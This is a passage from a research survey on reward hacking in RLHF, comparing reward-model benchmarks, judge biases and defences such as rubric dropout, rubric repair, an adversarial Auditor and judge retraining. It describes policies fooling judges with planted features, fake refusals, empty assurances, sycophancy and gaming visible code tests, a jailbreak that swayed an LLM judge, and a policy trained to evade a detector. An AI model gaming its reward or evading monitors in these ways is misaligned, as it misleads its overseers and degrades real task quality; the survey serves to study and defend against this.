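Subtracting gives f = 0.22, so a = 0.73/0.78, or about 0.94. On this simple account, the model relied on format for more than a fifth of the pairs, and the original test counted all of them as successes. If the formats had been assigned at random, its accuracy would have been 84 per cent.

LLM judges were no safer overall. The table compares that scalar model with the 70-billion-parameter judge from *Self-Taught Evaluators*:

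| Change to the items | Scalar model, 8B | Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Text read aloud by software and transcribed | 91 → 77 | 91 → 81 |
| Letters replaced with lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 91 → 59 |
| Mathematics formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 84 → 79 |
| Correct code labelled "bad", wrong code labelled "good" | 93 → 22 | 98 → 63 |
| Jailbreak prompt with an amoral character | 91 → 90 | 91 → 8 |

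The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly. The jailbreak hardly affected the scalar model but made the LLM judge prefer the harmful answer almost every time. Of the seven scalar models, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A RewardBench ranking may therefore reverse after a change that a reader would barely notice.

### Planted biases

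Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to test judges for 12 known biases. They started with human-labelled answer pairs from HelpSteer3. For a bias such as length or an authoritative tone, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs, and Zhou and colleagues dropped those whose verdict had changed. For other biases, they changed the order of the answers, added a claim about majority opinion, or stated the author's gender or race before the better answer.

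In their illustration of authority bias, one answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The other says the opposite and cites an invented book, the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. The measure is

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts right before the change

A judge that guesses afresh each time scores 50 per cent, and a consistent judge that ignores the feature scores zero.

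| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| Prometheus 7B v2 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 30.8 | 42.4 |

Some scalar models with high accuracy on unaltered pairs were also easily swayed by these biases, so accuracy on those pairs did not guarantee resistance.

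Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs with planted biases. Its overall sensitivity fell to 10.8 per cent, compared with 20.7 after ordinary judge training, but its accuracy was now higher on biased pairs (77.4 per cent) than on the originals (72.1). The judge may have learned to penalise features such as length or confidence, because the worse answer has the planted feature in most of the training and test pairs. The measure can't detect this opposite bias. A fair test would also need pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is better.

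### A judge prompt tuned on 15 cases

A judge can overfit through revisions to its prompt, even if its weights stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that scored code from 1 to 5. Its developers revised the judging prompt until the scores exactly matched the human scores on 80 per cent of 15 code directories. With the same prompt, the scores matched on 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54 directories.

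These figures correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the 12 matches stayed the same, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. With only 15 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the first figure is wide, from about 52 to 96 per cent. It is also too optimistic, because the developers tuned the prompt on those same cases.

The source of the labels also changed, from senior engineers for the 15 directories to a language model calibrated against their scores for the other 39. Some of the fall may therefore reflect disagreement between two models, so the result does not show exactly how much the tuning overfitted.

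### Whether scores predict policy training

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested prediction directly with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE Preference has 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 chat models. PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and 32 sampled answers to each.

They then used nine scalar reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the answer it ranked highest with a lower-ranked one, then trained one copy with DPO to prefer the higher-ranked answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models, without knowing which was which.

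A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how popular the policy trained against it would be. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between scores on their benchmark and popularity, whereas RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with popularity. All nine reward models had done well on RewardBench, but four of them produced policies that were rated slightly below the untrained Llama model.

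With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measure and subject, which inflates the highest correlation. A judge's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

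The training method also limits what the result shows. All the answers came from the starting model, so the policy could not produce new ones during training, receive high scores for them from the reward model and learn to produce more like them. Frick and colleagues note that online reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of overoptimisation.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87.

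Then 17 of the reward models trained that same Tulu model with PPO. Its average on nine tasks was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu, with very low scores | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
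| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and chose the best answers, but policies trained against them barely improved. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training, but that difference was enough to stop the benchmark scores from predicting how much a policy would improve. Among the first nine reward models, one scoring 49.8 produced as good a policy as one scoring 67.9.

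In the published figures, RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results have a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 when the three very low scorers are excluded. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but among the reasonable ones in this experiment, higher scores tended to go with worse policies because the highest scorers were mismatched with the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in other benchmarks. They recommend applying a top model's training recipe to a base model that matches the policy, rather than using the top model itself.

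The PPO column also shows each policy's best checkpoint across several settings, so two reward models could share the same peak even if the policy trained against one of them collapsed soon afterwards.

These two studies tested only scalar reward models. The evidence on LLM judges is less systematic but consistent with these results. In *R-Align*, two judges had almost equal accuracy, but the policy trained with one improved and the policy trained with the other collapsed. Liu and colleagues' agreement scores did not distinguish judges that policies hacked from judges whose policies kept high grades. Singh and colleagues' judges were less accurate on newer models' answers, so even an informative score can go out of date.

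Robustness may be a better guide to how a reward model performs under optimisation than accuracy on ordinary items. Wu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Its accuracy on the hard chat questions in RewardBench was 66.4 per cent, compared with 70.6 for a model trained normally, but on the reworded versions in reWordBench it scored 57.7 per cent, compared with 54.1. When each model selected the best of 64 answers, a Llama 3 70B judge preferred the robust model's choices in up to 59 per cent of cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains on reWordBench and in best-of-n selection, using a different training method. Neither result involved reinforcement learning.

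### What a fixed set cannot contain

The answers a policy writes late in training depend on the judge it was trained against. A benchmark's answers are chosen before the judge to be tested is known, so they cannot include the ones a policy would write after optimising against that judge.

A benchmark can miss a judge's error that is rare in the starting policy's answers but becomes common after optimisation. Suppose one answer in 10,000 from the starting policy contains a phrase that raises the judge's reward from 0.7 to 0.9. A benchmark of 1,865 answers drawn from that policy would have an 83 per cent chance of containing no answer with the phrase. The best policy under a KL penalty with λ = 0.02 would multiply the odds of the phrase appearing in an answer by exp(0.2/0.02), or about 22,000, so about 69 per cent of its answers would contain it.

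Adding known exploits to a benchmark helps detect only those exploits. JudgeBiasBench covers 12 biases, but a policy may find another. Fake refusals collected from Liu and colleagues' policy would show whether that trick works on other judges, but not which exploits a policy trained against those judges would find. Publishing the benchmark also lets developers train on it, after which a good score means less.

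None of the benchmarks described here includes answers from a policy trained against the judge under test, but PPE comes closest. For each prompt in its correctness set, a reward model scores K sampled answers, and the benchmark plots how often the highest-scoring answer is correct as K grows from 1 to 32. If a judge has no harmful errors, that rate should rise with K. On a set of Python programming problems, several reward models' top-scoring answers were correct less often as K grew, which is overoptimisation against the model being tested.

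Choosing the best of 32 answers is still mild pressure. It corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, and a flaw that appears in one answer in 1,000 would be present in only 3 per cent of groups of that size. The curves also leave out LLM judges. Frick and colleagues tested those on randomly chosen pairs because comparing 32 answers at a time was impractical. A judge that grades answers individually could complete the full test with 32 grades per prompt.

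A closer test would supply a starting policy, prompts and training settings instead of finished answers. Each judge would train its own copy of the policy, which would be scored against an answer key at regular intervals. The result would apply only to that policy and those settings, as Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models show, so a developer would still need to repeat the test with the policy they planned to train.

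## Defences applied while the policy trains

Researchers often assess defences by the gap between the training judge's score and a reference judge's, but a defence can shrink this gap mostly by keeping the policy from learning. Suppose both scores start at 50. Ordinary training raises the training judge's score to 90, while the reference judge's score peaks at 60 and then falls to 45. With a defence, the training judge's score ends at 55 and the reference judge's at 54. The gap is 1 point instead of 45, but stopping ordinary training when the reference judge's score peaked would have given a better model.

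A useful defence should raise the policy's score from an independent judge or answer key, ideally above that of the best checkpoint from an undefended run. KL penalties often fail to do this. Gao and colleagues found that their penalty worked no better than early stopping, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policy hacked its judge at every penalty they tried.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a different penalty, which steers training away from regions where the reward changes steeply with the policy's weights. The judge was Qwen2.5 1.5B and the task was primary-school arithmetic. Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Both penalties prevented most of the hacking, but gradient regularisation led to higher accuracy on the test questions. The paper warns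 that the method could itself cause hacking if the judge's reward has the wrong shape.

### Hiding some criteria at each step

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. If m(k) is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that is hidden, the reward is

reward = Σ m(k) · w(k) · g(k) / Σ m(k) · w(k)

The method scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judgements.

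Hiding criteria at random is meant to make narrow exploits unreliable. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. If each criterion is hidden half of the time, both leads average 2 points, but the narrow lead has a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for the broad lead. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

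The policies were Qwen3 models trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded them on other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. In the table, "late" is the average score Claude gave over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Best, full rubric | Best, half hidden | Late, full rubric | Late, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
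| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

At step 600, Claude accepted 46.0 per cent of the criteria for the ordinary 8-billion-parameter science policy and 53.4 per cent for the one trained with dropout. GPT-4o mini accepted similar shares for the two policies (89.5 and 88.3 per cent), so the late gains did not come from learning less.

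Dropout mainly slows the decline. It hardly changes the best scores, and the science policy trained without dropout was 10 points better at its peak than the dropout policy was late in training. A developer who can find the peak, perhaps with the self-internalisation gap or CHERRL's detector, would do better to stop training there. Using Claude to find it costs at least 20 times as much per token as using GPT-4o mini, but Claude is needed only at checkpoints.

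Most settings had only one run, and the three-point gain in the exception disappeared when the run was repeated. With half of the criteria hidden, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy scored 26.2 late in training in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 in the ordinary run. The seven-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but nobody has repeated that run.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times. One medical rubric has three criteria about an elbow injury becoming rare after the age of five. Dropout that hides each criterion independently half of the time hides all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, which requires one clustering pass before training. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain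 was measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs described above, and the stronger one scored higher than both Block Dropout runs.

Hiding too many criteria can also lower scores. With 60 per cent hidden, the larger medical policy's late score was half a point lower than in the ordinary run. Dropout also can't add criteria missing from the full rubric, so an answer that buries the advice about a baby's fever can still satisfy every subset of the earlier rubric.

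### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor (October 2026), attacks and repairs each rubric in up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the failure.
2. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks.
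3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the failure is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the change.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the added claim.

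Yang and colleagues wrote rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts and trained three policies on them. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge during training, and GPT-4.1 graded the results. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length, and the HealthBench-Hard figures use a different scoring method from those in *Rubric Dropout*.

| Policy | Test | Before training | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
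|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| | HealthBench-Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| | HealthBench-Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| | HealthBench-Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

Quality rises in every row, so the repairs did more than restrain the policies. But the evaluation judge is not very independent, because it belongs to the same family as the training judge. Yang and colleagues also don't report how the two judges' scores diverged during training. The policies may have learned more from better rubrics, whether or not those rubrics reduced hacking.

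The method adds several model calls per round for each prompt, although more than half of the prompts stop early after three rounds without an accepted repair. Repairs can also introduce flaws. When the attacker described possible failures without writing an answer that showed them, the rubrics' accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat pairs fell from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that such repairs penalise valid answers. In the full method, one model fills every role except verifier, so the quality judge may share the attacker's mistakes.

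### Looking inside the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (February 2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues look for exploitation in the reward model's activations. They first train a "Hacker" policy to earn high rewards from a frozen scalar reward model. A small network, the Auditor, uses the reward model's final-layer activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker is also rewarded for evading the Auditor, so the two improve against each other.

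The Auditor needs examples of exploitation, but a high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues therefore select examples by

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of a known good answer, in units of the gap between a good answer and a bad one. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in the activations, one from the bad answer to the good answer and the other from the bad answer to the Hacker's. If G is 1, S is 1 for an answer in an unrelated direction (C = 0) and 0.1 for one in nearly the same direction as the good answer (C = 0.9).

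The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward of a new policy:

adjusted reward = original reward × A^γ

Here A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81 per cent of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4 per cent.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show why a fall in hacking is not enough. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible code tests. Every row after the first reports a run that used PPO.

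| Defence | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Passes hidden code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| None | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

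The KL penalty and the averaged reward models reduced exploitation partly by limiting useful learning. The Auditor kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness and slightly improved the code. The hidden tests are the best evidence because they don't depend on a judge, but they show an improvement of only 1.3 points over no defence.

The Auditor also cut the reward for genuine answers by about a fifth, and stronger settings of γ suppressed more good behaviour. Training took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs. An Auditor trained on sycophancy transferred well to excessive length, but detection was close to chance for transfer to or from code.

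Beigi and colleagues report that the Auditor misclassified 4 to 9 per cent of answers. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the reported AUROCs are 0.79 to 0.84, so the error rates were probably measured on an easier set of answers. The method also needs access to activations, so it cannot be used with most proprietary judges, and it has been tested only on scalar reward models.

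### Adding more judges

Averaging several judges should cancel errors that only one of them makes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on primary-school arithmetic. They asked a judge whether an answer was correct, without showing it a reference answer, and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. When the policy, Qwen3 4B, judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90, almost as fast as with an answer key.

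With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy repeated its final answer and added empty assurances that this was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged rewards from four judges: the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found templates that most judges accepted.

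Averaging the judges' log-probabilities can reward an exploit even when one judge detects it. Suppose four judges each give an honest attempt a 50 per cent chance of being right, for an average log-probability of −0.69. An exploit that raises three of them to 99 per cent and lowers the fourth to 20 per cent scores −0.41, so training favours it. Using the lowest score would block this exploit, but would also let one overly strict judge reject good answers. Running four judges of similar size also takes roughly four times the compute of running one.

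Showing the judge the correct answers to a few prompts worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when it saw answers for 10 per cent of the prompts and declined only slightly with 1 per cent. Rentschler and Roberts think these answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm may also help, because it penalises a confident rejection heavily. An exploit that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 gains 0.095. If seeing the correct answer lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.0001, the loss is 9.2. Losses of that size on 1 per cent of prompts would cancel almost all of the gain on the rest.

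*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds an opponent instead of another judge. Two copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy debate each other while a weaker, frozen Gemini model judges, and the policy trains on both sides of the debate. The paper measures hacking by how well the judge distinguishes right final answers from wrong ones, which can be checked against an answer key.

### Retraining the judge on the policy's answers

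Repairs such as Zhao and colleagues' Master-RM, or rewards for sound reasons, leave the judge fixed once policy training begins. The alternative is to keep updating it:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the judge's rewards update the policy.
2. Someone or something labels a sample of the new answers.
3. The judge trains on those labels.
4. The updated judge rewards the next batch.

Everything depends on the labels, which can come from people, a stronger model or, where code can check the answer, a rule.

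If the judge labels its own training data, its mistakes can become more frequent. Suppose an exploit fools the judge 60 per cent of the time, and the judge labels each answer by a majority of five independent votes. It will then label the exploit as good 68 per cent of the time. If each new judge reproduces the previous judge's labels, the rate rises to 81 per cent in the second round and 95 per cent in the third. An exploit that starts at 40 per cent falls to 5 per cent after three rounds. Using the policy to label the data is no safer if the policy has learned to prefer the exploit.

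*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a rule-based checker to help train its judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar reward model that also read the reference answer. For each mathematics problem, they took an answer from the policy that the checker had accepted, and an assistant model rewrote it to reach a wrong result. The judge learned to score the original higher. In their tests, the checker rejected more than a third of correct answers, but 96 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct, which makes it a good source of positive examples.

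The table averages five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B policy | Llama 3.2 1B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed judge | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Judge updated during training | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints 38.9 for the Qwen policy with the fixed judge, but the five scores it lists average 29.2.)

Updating the judge prevented the collapse and improved real accuracy, but it beat the rule alone by only half a point. It also required training a second model and using an assistant to write the wrong answers. The method would be more valuable where rules can't determine whether an answer is correct, but it would then need another source of labels.

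Hong and colleagues also tracked the retrained judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, which stayed around 89.7 per cent throughout, while the fixed judge had started at 89.4 per cent. Retraining turned a collapse into a gain but barely changed static accuracy, so a developer who monitored only static accuracy would have missed the benefit.

The judge's wrong examples were rewritten answers, not the policy's actual exploits. Retraining the reward model once on actual exploits worked less well in Beigi and colleagues' experiments, where the policy trained against it still gamed 32 per cent of coding tasks. The tasks differ, but continuing to update the judge may matter as much as the choice of examples.

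### Models that judge their own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had one model write answers, grade them and train on the resulting preferences. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had the model grade its own judgements as well, so that its judging could improve along with its answers. More recent work measures whether the judging improves.

*J-Zero* (2026) trains three models together, one to write problems, one to solve them and one to judge. The judge's average score on RM-Bench rose from 92.6 to 94.0 over the rounds. Its accuracy rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent on hard pairs and fell from 97.4 to 96.7 per cent on easy ones. Joint training therefore didn't weaken the judge's general ability. But RM-Bench's answers are fixed, so these scores don't show whether the judge resisted exploits that the solver had learned.

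*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes an 11-billion-parameter judge of images and text that was trained on pairs and labels it had made itself. Its scores improved by about 10 per cent in the first round and 3 per cent in each of the next three. In a blind check of 20 examples, the reasoning from later rounds was better than the earlier reasoning in 55 per cent of cases and worse in 10 per cent. Self-labelling doesn't always cause drift, but no policy was being optimised against this judge.

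The evidence is mixed when a policy trains on its own verdicts. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B learned to solve simple integrals by judging its own solutions. It wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of answers throughout, yet its accuracy kept improving. In Zhou's experiments with Qwen3 4B, self-judging raised the acceptance rate without improving accuracy, and five rounds of training changed little. With the same algorithm, rewarding exact matches with the answer key raised accuracy by three percentage points and left the judge's acceptance rate almost unchanged.

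The judges' initial leniency may explain much of the difference. Zhou's Qwen judge accepted 65 per cent of its own wrong answers before training, so the policy could gain reward without solving more problems. A Llama 3.1 8B judge that started at 13 per cent, close to the rate in *RLSR*, had a milder version of the problem. Training length also matters, since Rentschler and Roberts' policy improved for a long time before it collapsed. They found little difference between a judge that changed with the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, so updating the judge's weights apparently had little effect on its judging in the shorter runs.

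Training may still need labels from outside the model. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite URPO, a method whose purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable internal judge without human preference data. They also warn that the judge and policy can adapt to each other until they settle on a new, less visible form of hacking.

### Optimising a prompt instead of weights

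Reinforcement learning stores an exploit in billions of weights, where nobody can read it, whereas a prompt optimiser leaves the weights unchanged and rewrites the model's instructions to raise its reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, November 2026) compares the two methods on Qwen3 30B, using an optimiser called GEPA. In GEPA, a strong language model reads sample answers with their rewards and proposes better instructions.

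One of their three tasks uses an LLM judge with a known weakness. The model must link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, then list reasons its links might be invalid. The judge reads these criticisms along with the chain, so a model gets a higher reward by leaving them out. The other two tasks reward following misleading hints and agreeing with the delusions of users who trust AI.

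Prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the trick in plain language. A monitoring model detected the trick more consistently from these prompts than from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the instructions describing the trick, the edited prompts led to less hacking and a higher true reward than the unedited ones, though the training reward fell.

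The researchers told the deleting model which exploit to remove, but a developer might not know what to remove. In most of the experiments, they also asked the optimiser to look for exploits, because it otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many answers from the model to converge as prompt optimisation did. On two of the three tasks, however, no prompt fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompt optimisation to find flaws in a reward before training a model's weights on that reward.

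In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi describes an exploit of this kind in a working system. A judge favoured certain terms, and the optimiser began every explanation with a fixed introduction full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. The added terms were visible in the new prompt.

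However, Biddulph and Carroll found rare prompts that caused hacking indirectly, without describing it, which makes the exploit harder to spot by reading the prompt. *Optimizing the Score* adds that even a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially and affect different inputs differently, so developers need to test the model's answers as well as read its prompt.
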